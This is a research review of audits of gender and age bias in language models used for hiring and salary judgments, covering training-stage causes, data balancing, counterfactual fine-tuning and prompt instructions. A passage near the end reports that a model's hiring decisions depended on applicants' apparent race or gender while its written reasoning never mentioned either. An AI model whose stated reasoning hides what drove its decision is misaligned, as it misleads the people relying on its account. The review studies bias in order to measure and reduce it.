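In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. The experiment covered 70 occupations, with ten job descriptions for each. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so men and women had the better CV and the first position equally often.

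The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, so the names had caused it.

The order in which applicants were listed mattered more than their gender. The models chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time. If the two effects add up, a woman listed first would be chosen in 50 + 6.9 + 13.5 = 70.4% of comparisons, and a woman listed second in 50 + 6.9 − 13.5 = 43.4%. An auditor who always listed the man first would then conclude that the models favour men.

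### Higher salary estimates for men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (November 2026) asked models to estimate salaries and found the opposite pattern. They took 2,484 anonymous resumes from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for a woman and one for a man from each of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In each role, the models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

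The men's versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap favoured men in all 48 ways the team analysed the data. Giving the model the role of a fairness-trained expert did not reliably shrink the gap.

However, besides the name, the versions also differed in title (such as Mr. or Mrs.), pronouns, and a few gendered descriptions. One resume, for example, presented the woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter might expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager regardless of gender, so part of the gap could be a response to the described role.

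To separate the effect of the names from that of the descriptions, the team took 300 of the resumes and combined each set of names with each set of descriptions. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-3.5, which left four models. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Model and role | Man's name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
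|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19%* | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45%* | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47%* | +2.85% | +3.32% |

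The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the name clearly did so in only four. In those four, the name accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total. GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of favouring men when the descriptions were the same.

The descriptions still matter for fairness because models that write resumes describe women and men differently, and a second model that assigns higher salaries to "decisive" candidates than to "empathetic" ones turns that difference into a pay gap. This effect is mediated by the descriptions, while the direct effect comes from the name alone. The size of the mediated effect in real applications is uncertain because a language model invented the leadership phrases and other descriptions, and the team did not check them with human readers.

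### Warmth and agency in the recommendations

In the written recommendations, every model used a larger share of warm adjectives for women, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and a larger share of agentic ones for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. This resembles what Wan and colleagues found in ChatGPT's reference letters. But models often repeat words from the resume. The team had inserted "strong" only into the men's versions of the resume, and that word made up about two-thirds of the agentic adjectives.

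When Keita and colleagues deleted the inserted words from both recommendations in each pair, the gaps in the recruiter role shrank to between 0 and 1.26 points for warmth and between 0.01 and 0.53 for agency, although most of DeepSeek's warmth gap remained.

The experiment with 300 resumes is a cleaner test because it varied the name while the descriptions stayed the same. Of its 16 estimates of the name's effect on warmth and agency, only one was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini used slightly fewer agentic adjectives for men, which goes against the stereotype. The name alone changed some salaries but had little effect on how the models described the applicant. The recommendations were at most three sentences long, which may have left less room for stereotypes than a full reference letter.

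The suggested jobs also differed little by gender. Women's and men's lists shared few exact titles, but in a small check on eight resumes, GPT-4o-mini's lists differed just as much between two runs of the same prompt. The first job on men's lists was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 points more often, which the leadership phrases in their resumes could explain.

### Why the audits disagree about gender

Much of the conflict comes from what the auditors asked the models to produce and whether the resumes were truly identical. Other design differences mostly affect the size of a gap, though some can reverse it.

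*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the type of output affects gender gaps. Seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered three separate questions about the same 120 resumes: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired, and most results also showed higher qualification ratings for women. Yet five of the seven models offered women less pay on average. Since the resumes did not change, the direction of the gap depended on the question.

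DeepSeek shows a similar reversal across studies. It called women back 2.12 points more often in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but when acting as a recruiter in the November study, it estimated higher salaries for men, even with identical descriptions. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek. One plausible explanation is that models learned about salaries from text that reflects real pay, which is higher for men, while developers trained them to avoid more obvious discrimination, such as rejecting women. None of these audits tests that explanation.

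GPT-4o-mini's results no longer conflict when the content is identical. It was among the models that chose women more often in Rozado's experiment, and it stopped estimating higher salaries for men once the descriptions matched. Its preference for older men in the *Nature* study also came from resumes that were not identical.

Rozado tested the effect of pairwise choice by having the same models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model had a significant gap. This is much weaker than the preference in the paired choices, and rounding may partly explain the difference. If a model would rate two applicants 8.2 and 8.4 on a finer scale, both get an 8 in whole numbers, but the second wins every paired comparison. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) also used single scores for freelancers and found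 little or no discrimination against women by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) examines whether paired audits measure discrimination or only an effect of the response format. This probably depends on the kind of hiring decision. Paired choices exaggerate how often gender would matter among applicants of very different quality, but they reasonably model a final choice between two equally strong candidates.

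An explicit gender label usually strengthens the preference produced by a name. When Rozado added a line stating the applicant's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, the pay gaps of Mistral and the smallest Llama model were about twice as large with stated pronouns as with gendered names. But a label can also reverse the result, as it did for GPT 5.4's salary recommendations in the 2026 *PNAS* study.

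The mix of occupations matters too. The models Rozado tested chose women more often than men in all 70 occupations, though for carpenters the difference could be due to chance. They chose women more often in occupations where women hold more of the jobs, with a correlation of 0.48. An and colleagues found that women scored higher in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found significant bias against men in at least one industry for seven of ten models, and the bias was strongest in healthcare. These results suggest that occupation affects the size of women's advantage. In the *PNAS* study, however, men had the advantage in some occupations, and the average across occupations was near zero.

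Model generation is a weak explanation for the conflicting results. The June 2026 audit suggests a shift from favouring men in 2023 to favouring women or neither gender, but it included only one model from 2023. An and colleagues found that another version of that model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two further studies that tested exactly the same version of GPT-3.5, so model generation can't explain why one found extensive gender and racial bias in resume screening and the other found none.

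The type of system may matter more. Wilson and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, found that three models used to rank resumes favoured women's names only 11% of the time. These were embedding models, which rank a resume by its similarity to a job description. An assistant answers questions about an applicant instead, so there is little reason to expect the same preferences. The 11% figure also doesn't separate cases where the models favoured men's names from cases where they favoured neither.

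### Audits that vary age

There is much less evidence on age because most audits hold it fixed or leave it out. Bone and colleagues appear to have run the only large audit that varies graduation year, gender and race together. Their applicants were either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old, based on graduation year, and competed for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. All ten post-trained models called back older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, and most favoured women.

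The study's main regression estimates separate effects for age and gender, so it can't show whether age hurts women more than men. If the two effects simply add up, older men would fare worse than older women, the reverse of what the *Nature* study found.

Bone and colleagues also counted how often an applicant would be shut out almost everywhere, meaning that at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. This happened to 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% and differed more by age than by race or gender.

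These profiles listed only one job title, a degree, a school with the graduation year, and some skills, with no work history. The penalty may therefore reflect an apparently stalled career as well as age. Older applicants in the *Nature* study had longer careers, which could explain why that study found a small advantage for age and this one found a penalty, even if models treat age itself the same way in both. The ten models tested here were also mid-sized open models, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial assistants.

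A test by Guey, Zhang and colleagues in *BiasLab* (January 2026) seems to point the other way. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, how far they agreed that "organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and also asked with "younger" and "older" swapped. They asked both versions in 12 languages, scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), reversed the sign for the swapped statement, and averaged the two. By this measure, nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers, mostly by a small amount.

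The average is misleading because GPT-5.2 tended to disagree with both statements. It scored −1.47 on the first, which is clear disagreement. Its score on the second was +0.91 after the change of sign, so its actual answers averaged −0.91. The mean of −1.47 and +0.91 is −0.28, which counts as a lean towards older workers. The article describes the second result as a weak endorsement of older workers, but its scoring formula implies that the model disagreed with the statement.

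By that formula, eight of the ten models rejected both statements, and most of them more firmly rejected the one favouring younger workers. Gemini 3 Flash was neutral on the statement favouring older workers, and only Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it. The same problem affects *BiasLab*'s finding that all ten models prefer female managers, since GPT-5.2 disagreed with both the statement that men are more effective managers and the statement that women are.

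*BiasLab* also contains no applicants, and a model that rejects a generalisation about age can still pick the younger of two people, just as an employer can. Guey and colleagues did not ask about older women and older men separately, but they recommend doing so.

Other evidence on age is anecdotal. In *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham (2026) describes telling ChatGPT that a technology company wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asking which age group to hire. ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 45. Some months later, the same test produced "30s–50s". Because the two answers differ so much, they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would judge an actual applicant.

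The evidence on older women compared with equally qualified older men therefore comes from only one large audit. The audit used very short profiles, and its main results do not isolate that comparison.

### How models compare with employers

Recent models favour women more consistently than employers do. The June 2026 audit copied much of Kline and colleagues' design, including the names, so the comparison is fairly direct. Some employers in their experiment leaned towards men and others towards women, with no gap on average, whereas ten of the twelve newer models leaned towards women and none clearly leaned towards men.

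Pay gaps in the models' judgments run in the same direction as those among employers. Across industries, the gaps in Gerszberg and colleagues' study were less than 3 cents on the dollar, compared with 16 cents among full-time workers in the US. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the US figure includes differences in occupation and experience, while the models evaluated identical resumes.

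The direction also matches for age, at least in the audit by Bone and colleagues. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly in percentage points, because a model that must choose between two similar applicants picks each about half the time, while employers call back far fewer than half. If younger and older applicants together average 50%, a gap of 1.2 points means rates of 50.6% and 49.4%, a relative drop of about 2%. A gap of 12.7 points means 56.35% and 43.65%, a drop of about 23%.

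Kline and colleagues found a relative drop of 2.5% for applicants of roughly the same ages, so the model with the smallest age gap is close to the average large employer and the one with the largest is far worse. Neumark, Burn and Button found even larger drops of 30% to 47%, but their oldest applicants were about 65, and the model audit included nobody over 58. Forced choices may also exaggerate the models' age gap, as they appear to do for gender.

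Research has not settled whether employers penalise older women more than older men. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, analysed 14 million applications on a Chinese job platform and found that the chance of being hired falls after age 30, with the decline starting earlier for women. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency's records and found that the gender gap in shortlisting was widest among applicants aged 46 to 55, with 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women shortlisted. Neither study assigned age and gender at random, so differences in qualifications could contribute to these results. Fousiani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Too old to telework?*, varied applicants' characteristics experimentally in three studies with human evaluators and found that age affected hiring recommendations but gender did not.

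## Which training stage creates the preferences, and what changing the data does

If a hiring preference first appears in post-training, cleaning up web data might not remove it. Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of where such preferences arise, but they varied gender, race and disability, not age.

### Ten pairs of models

The researchers tested 29 models, 20 post-trained and nine base, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they created 100 candidates with education, work experience, grades and skills drawn mostly from official data about the job. They made eight versions of each candidate's resume, one for every combination of gender, race and disability status, and stated these traits openly in a short block of text. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

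The candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gives to each feature. For candidates *i* and *j*, they fitted

log [P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = sum of weight × (value for *i* − value for *j*) over all features

Ten of the post-trained models have a matching base version. In the base versions, being female had a weight of 0.0255, so a woman would beat an equally qualified man 50.6% of the time. Post-training increased that weight by 0.1008, or 396%, which raised her chance to 53.2%. The advantage of Black candidates grew by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

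The paired design makes it fairly safe to attribute the change to post-training, but base models aren't always products of web text alone. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen 2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Two of the ten pairs are Qwen 2.5 models, so their base versions may already contain some of what post-training usually adds.

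### The female advantage relative to qualifications

The 396% increase is misleading on its own, because post-training raised nearly everything else too. In the ten pairs, it increased the weights of the five qualifications by 235% to 352%. The base models barely responded to qualifications. A measure of fit, which is 0 when the features explain nothing, was about 0 for the base models and 0.29 for the post-trained ones.

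Dividing the weight for being female by the weight for a qualification gives the female advantage in units of that qualification. The growth in the last column is much smaller than 396%:

| Qualification | Weight before | Weight after | Female advantage before | Female advantage after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 1.19 years | 1.31 years | 10% |
| Work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 0.27 years | 0.32 years | 16% |
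| General skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 0.34 standard deviations | 0.42 standard deviations | 21% |
| Grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 0.18 standard deviations | 0.25 standard deviations | 42% |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 0.29 of the full set | 0.43 of the full set | 48% |

In this kind of regression, a weight reflects both how strong a preference is and how random the choices are:

weight = strength of preference / randomness of choices

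A model that picks almost at random has small weights for everything, whatever it has learned. If post-training had only made the choices less random, every weight would have grown by the same factor and the last column would contain zeros. Most of the 396% growth in the female weight is therefore shared with the weights for a degree or a year of experience. The rest is uncertain because the standard error of the base models' female weight is about 17% of the weight itself. Growth of 10% or 20% could easily be chance, and even 48% is borderline.

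The same calculation reverses the finding about disability. The disability penalty grew about 2.5-fold in post-training, but the weight of every qualification grew more. Relative to qualifications, the penalty therefore shrank by 25% to 44%. Before post-training it cancelled out 1.6 years of education, and afterwards only 0.9 years.

The absolute change matters to applicants because employers use post-trained models, and a man who competes with an equally qualified woman loses more often after post-training. The relative change is the better measure of whether post-training taught the models to prefer women, and it is small.

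### A stereotype before, a general lean after

Less randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the female advantage also varied differently across occupations after post-training. In the base models, it was close to zero in the occupation with the fewest women and about 0.05 in the one with the most. This is a weak form of a familiar stereotype, plausibly learned from web text. After post-training, the corresponding weights were about 0.11 and 0.15. The difference between the two occupations stayed near 0.04, whereas it should have grown roughly fourfold, to about 0.2, if post-training had only reduced randomness. Post-training seems to have added a similar lean towards women in every occupation, including those where the base models had none.

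Post-training also changed how models reward experience. The post-trained models give a woman about 4% more credit than a man for each year of work, while in the base models the difference is close to zero. This is the reverse of the pattern in the *Nature* study, where age raised men's scores more than women's. It is only a hint about age, because the dates on these resumes count back from a fixed application date, so candidates with more experience also tend to look older.

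Only the audit by Bone and colleagues compared base and post-trained models while varying age, and it found that post-training made models less likely to call back older applicants. A change in randomness could again explain this result. If the base models already leaned slightly against older applicants but chose almost at random, making their choices less random would widen the gap without creating a new preference. Dividing the age effect by the effect of a relevant skill, before and after post-training, would help separate the two explanations.

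Research outside hiring fits this division between the stages. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias across more than 780 saved copies of models, measuring how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version that reversed the stereotype. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off, and post-training changed it only slightly. Bias towards a stereotype was also stronger when its words occurred together more often in the training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining.

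That advice may be right for stereotyped associations but wrong for hiring choices. The probability a model assigns to a sentence reflects what it has learned to expect, but in a hiring prompt it has to act on what it reads. Two models could assign the same probability to "she is a nurse" and still differ in how they treat female applicants.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, observed both patterns in one model. They asked Olmo 3 7B for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, before post-training and after each of its three stages, using prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. The odds of the worker being a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the base model's workers had been women, the share would have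 risen to 70%, 73% and 76%. Yet carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, and secretaries and nurses mostly female.

The first increase is less certain than the odds suggest, because the base model received a differently worded prompt. The later stages shared a prompt, but their confidence intervals overlap. Still, the pattern resembles the one in hiring, with more women in every occupation but the same ranking of occupations. That ranking probably comes from the training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that an earlier OLMo base model wrote about women and men in each occupation in proportions close to those in its training data.

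### Looking for the cause in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the only model family in the hiring study with fully public training data, so Wang and colleagues searched it to find out why disabled candidates fared worse than women and Black candidates. The first stage of its post-training uses about 2.15 million examples, and they had an AI judge classify the 110,295 that concern safety. Disability appeared in 4.6% of these safety examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race.

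They then measured how post-training changed the effect of each label inside the 32-billion-parameter model. For each layer, they calculated how far adding a label such as "female" moves the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate, then subtracted the same figure for the base model. At the last layer, the difference was +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. The two models differed little in the early layers and diverged in later ones, which suggests that the preference forms as the model computes its answer.

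The internal measurements show where the preference appears, and the counts of equality content may explain it. But with only three groups, many other differences between them would produce the same ranking. The ranking also matches the results only partly. More of the equality content was about race than gender, and the internal shift was larger for race, but across all the post-trained models the advantage was larger for women than for Black candidates.

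Gadhia and colleagues, who analysed the same post-training dataset, give a further reason for doubt. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations they studied were about men. Neither count would lead anyone to expect the model to make more of its workers women, so how often women appeared in those jobs doesn't by itself explain the shift.

Retraining would give better evidence than further counting. Researchers could add examples about disability to the public dataset, repeat the post-training, and check whether the hiring penalty changes. They could test the same idea for age by adding examples about older workers, which Wang and colleagues did not count.

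Another option is to swap the post-training data of two base models and see whether a bias stays with the base model or follows the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning, and found that they mostly stayed with the base model. Nobody seems to have done it for hiring preferences.

### An expertise direction

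An association can also remain inside a model without affecting its answers. In August 2026, Fuentes and Mueller tested for this in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* by looking for an internal representation of expertise in three small post-trained models.

They wrote some sentences in the voice of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and others in the voice of a beginner. Each sentence produces a list of numbers inside the model, called its activations. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' average gives the expertise direction *e*. The score for any later prompt is how far its activations *h* point along that direction:

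expertise score = *h* · *e* / |*e*|

With two dimensions, *e* = (3, 4) and *h* = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2.

The team asked the models work questions from 20 occupations and added a remark about the user, such as "I'm a woman". The scores differed between groups, but not in a consistent direction. The smaller Gemma model gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. In the larger Gemma model, Black and Hispanic women scored higher than other groups and white men scored considerably lower. Gender gaps varied a lot between occupations and models, with no general tendency to represent women as less expert. Adding the user's occupation usually reduced the differences, as one would expect if the models use group membership to fill in missing information.

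Post-training mostly left the ranking of the groups unchanged, which again points to pretraining as the source of the associations. The age test compared only adults with children, so it can't show how the models represent older women.

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 resumes for a job in information technology, each under names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. To check whether the direction affects decisions, they pushed the activations along it while the model was answering. The share of candidates the models would hire changed as follows:

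| Model | Pushed towards beginner | Unchanged | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can therefore change hiring decisions, but the models may not normally rely on it. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the model relied on expertise.

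The more serious gap is that no single task showed gender changing the score and the score then changing who gets hired. Gender affected the score when users asked questions, and the score affected decisions when the researchers changed it directly. Fuentes and Mueller describe the internal signals in the hiring task as differing between demographic groups, but their detailed results show no significant difference by race or gender in either the expertise scores or the hiring rates.

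### Swapping words in the corpus

The clearest evidence that training text causes a gender bias comes from a retraining experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues. Their test sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. They chose sentences that two OLMo 2 models understood when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the occupation and misread when it didn't. They then took a short stretch of the training data, swapped the stereotypical pronouns in documents that mentioned those occupations, and retrained the models on the edited data.

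The bias fell in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations. The researchers also repeated the training with the original text, so the drop isn't just an effect of retraining. They edited the text for only 500 training steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger, and measured the result immediately afterwards, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would last through the rest of pretraining, when training returns to unedited text.

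Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original text and adds an altered copy. For example, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) takes news sentences about 60 occupations, adds versions with the gendered words swapped, and continues a model's pretraining on both.

This could also remove an association between gender and age, even if nobody edits the ages. Take an invented corpus with 100 women and 100 men:

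| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 40 | 60 |

The corpus already has as many women as men, so balancing their numbers would change nothing. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every person gives 100 people in each of the four combinations of gender and age group, so women are no longer younger than men on average.

Swapping gender is relatively easy in text because English marks it in a few words, though mechanical swaps create some nonsense, such as men who give birth. Swapping age is harder because, as on a resume, the work history has to change too. If an editor changed "aged 28" to "aged 58" and left the work history alone, a model trained on many such biographies could learn that older workers have stalled careers. In pictures, swapping gender could also change apparent age.

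### Balancing images

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that image-recognition models could still link activities and objects to a gender even when each label appeared equally often with women and men. This can happen because pictures contain things that nobody has labelled. For example, if children appear more often in pictures of women cooking than in pictures of men cooking, a model can use the children as a clue to gender.

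The closest experiment to one on web images is larger and more recent. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models that match pictures to captions, each on a billion examples. They compared the original data with versions that had equal numbers of women and men and no correlation between gender and occupation. To measure the remaining bias, they averaged over occupations the difference

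|average match of the occupation with pictures of men − average match with pictures of women|

Balancing reduced this difference, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues called it insufficient for fair behaviour in later uses. They also tried to remove correlations between gender and objects that might stand in for an occupation, such as briefcases. This made the models more neutral about gender when a picture contained no evidence of it but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

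The timing results suggest that late training on balanced data can fix some biases in an existing model better than others. A general tendency to guess "man" rather than "woman" depended mostly on the last data the model saw, so a final 10% of training on balanced data largely corrected it. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total amount of balanced training, whether it came early or late. The association between women and youth also links two attributes, so if it behaves the same way, a short round of fine-tuning would only weaken it.

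The team examined gender and occupation, so the results don't show what would happen with age. The models also made no hiring decisions. The same algorithm could balance age groups, since it accepts any labelled attribute.

### Filtering and who contributes

Filtering removes documents instead of rewriting them, and its effects are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size, trained on different selections of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their bias tests but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by estimated quality raised overall bias by 3.70 percentage points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 in another.

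Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, overall bias on the same test had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Two otherwise identical models would typically differ by about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2), nearly as much as the 1.85-point drop. For some types of bias, the range across the ten models was far wider. A developer who filters a corpus once, trains one model and sees less bias can't be sure that the filter was responsible.

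The *Nature* study by Guilbeault and colleagues also proposes involving more diverse contributors, but does not test this. The effect would depend on why women look young online. If the people who choose the pictures prefer young women, a more diverse group might choose pictures of older women more often. But if, for example, film studios mostly employ young actresses, a more diverse group of editors would still have mostly young actresses to illustrate. Before training any model, researchers could get some idea of the effect by comparing the age gap in pictures that different groups of contributors upload for the same occupation.

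### Fine-tuning on matched prompts

Developers can train the finished model to treat matched cases alike without changing the corpus. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training that rewards good answers, improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

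The proposed explanation involves the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. Ordinary training compares several answers to the same prompt, but never compares the answers that a man and a woman receive. The reward model used in the study also scored the same answer higher when the prompt described the person as white or male. This gender bias is the opposite of the preference for women that post-training produced in hiring, so post-training may not always favour women.

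One of the methods they developed adds a penalty when the two prompts in a pair lead to answers with different average rewards, μ and μ′:

penalty = ½ (μ − μ′)²

If the answers to the man's prompt average 6 and those to the woman's average 5, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the averages together. The reward model may score the two prompts differently, so a refined version swaps the gendered words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups without lowering the overall quality of the answers. Models also continued to adapt when a person's race or gender was relevant, as it may be in a medical question.

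The study concerns the quality of advice and similar open-ended answers, so we don't know whether the method would change hiring scores. An employer or developer could apply it to pairs of identical resumes, but the result would depend on which pairs they chose. Suppose a model scores young women two points above young men and older women two points below older men. Training it only on pairs from recent graduates would teach it to stop favouring young women but might leave the penalty for older women in place. The training set would need pairs from across the age range, and the developer would need to test the model on ages and occupations outside it.

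### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have retrained a model on a corpus with a changed age skew and then measured its hiring judgments. Some experiments edit text and measure how models interpret pronouns, others balance images and measure links to occupations, and audits measure hiring judgments without changing the data. Nobody has combined these methods, so the link between web images and judgments of applicants remains untested.

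A direct test would train a vision-language model on four versions of the same corpus:

| Version | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Original |
| B | Women and men equally old within each occupation | Original |
| C | Original | Women and men equally old within each occupation |
| D | Women and men equally old within each occupation | Women and men equally old within each occupation |

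Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the images, and comparing A with C isolates the effect of the text. Balancing removes or repeats some examples, so the researchers would also need a version of A with the same number of random removals and repetitions. They could start with the labels that Girrbach and colleagues released for LAION-400M, but someone would have to add ages.

Every model would then receive the same post-training and score the same resumes under women's and men's names, with graduation dates that suggest younger and older applicants. The outcome would be

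(older women − younger women) − (older men − younger men)

Suppose age hurts women by 3 points more than men for version A, and by 1 point more for version B. The age skew in the images would then have caused two of those three points. If A and B gave the same result, the skew in the images would parallel the bias without causing it, at least for that model. Testing the models with and without photographs would show whether a skew in images can affect judgments based on text alone. The researchers should also repeat the measurement before post-training, although base models may respond too weakly to resumes for a small effect to be visible.

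Because results vary randomly between training runs, measuring the effect of a data change requires training many models. If the outcome varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of half a point (an invented figure), detecting an effect of half a point with 80% probability takes about 16 models per version of the data. That is feasible for small models, but they are also worse at judging resumes.

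Editing only a short stretch of training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would take less compute, and their result shows that it can produce a measurable change. But the link between gender and occupation in the image models depended on the total amount of balanced training, so a brief edit would probably understate the effect of the full skew. Finding an effect with a brief edit would therefore be good evidence that the images matter, while finding none would be weak evidence that they don't.

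## Changes at the moment of decision

Most employers use a model that another company trained, so they can't edit its training data. But they can change the prompt, the information the model reads and the person who makes the final choice. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can also edit the model's internal activity while it answers.

### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest change to make is adding an instruction to the prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. This June 2026 audit used 60 finance and healthcare resumes in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve women's and twelve men's names. The instruction was to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, not to guess gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.

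Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on a ten-point scale without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. The main statistical analysis estimated the reduction at 0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction therefore removed at most about two-fifths of the gap, and possibly none. Llama showed no clear gap without the instruction but scored women significantly higher with it. The audit tried only one wording, but the 2026 *PNAS* study also found that asking for neutrality changed almost nothing.

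Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that an anti-bias instruction can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. They tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the hiring prompt was simple, gaps between groups were close to zero. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, its location, a culture description from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

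Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

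Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited them to the top 10% of applicants. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

An employer should therefore test the full prompt it uses, with names swapped, and repeat the test when it changes the prompt or the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* points out that either change can alter the size and direction of the bias.

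### Hiding names, pronouns and photographs

Removing names worked much better than telling models to ignore them. In the Japanese audit, software replaced each name with a placeholder, which reduced women's advantage by 0.135 points, from 0.139 in the analysis that included the redacted resumes. This was almost inevitable because the women's and men's versions were identical without names, so any remaining gap was noise. The result confirms that the software caught every name and that the versions differed in no other way, but real resumes contain many more clues to gender.

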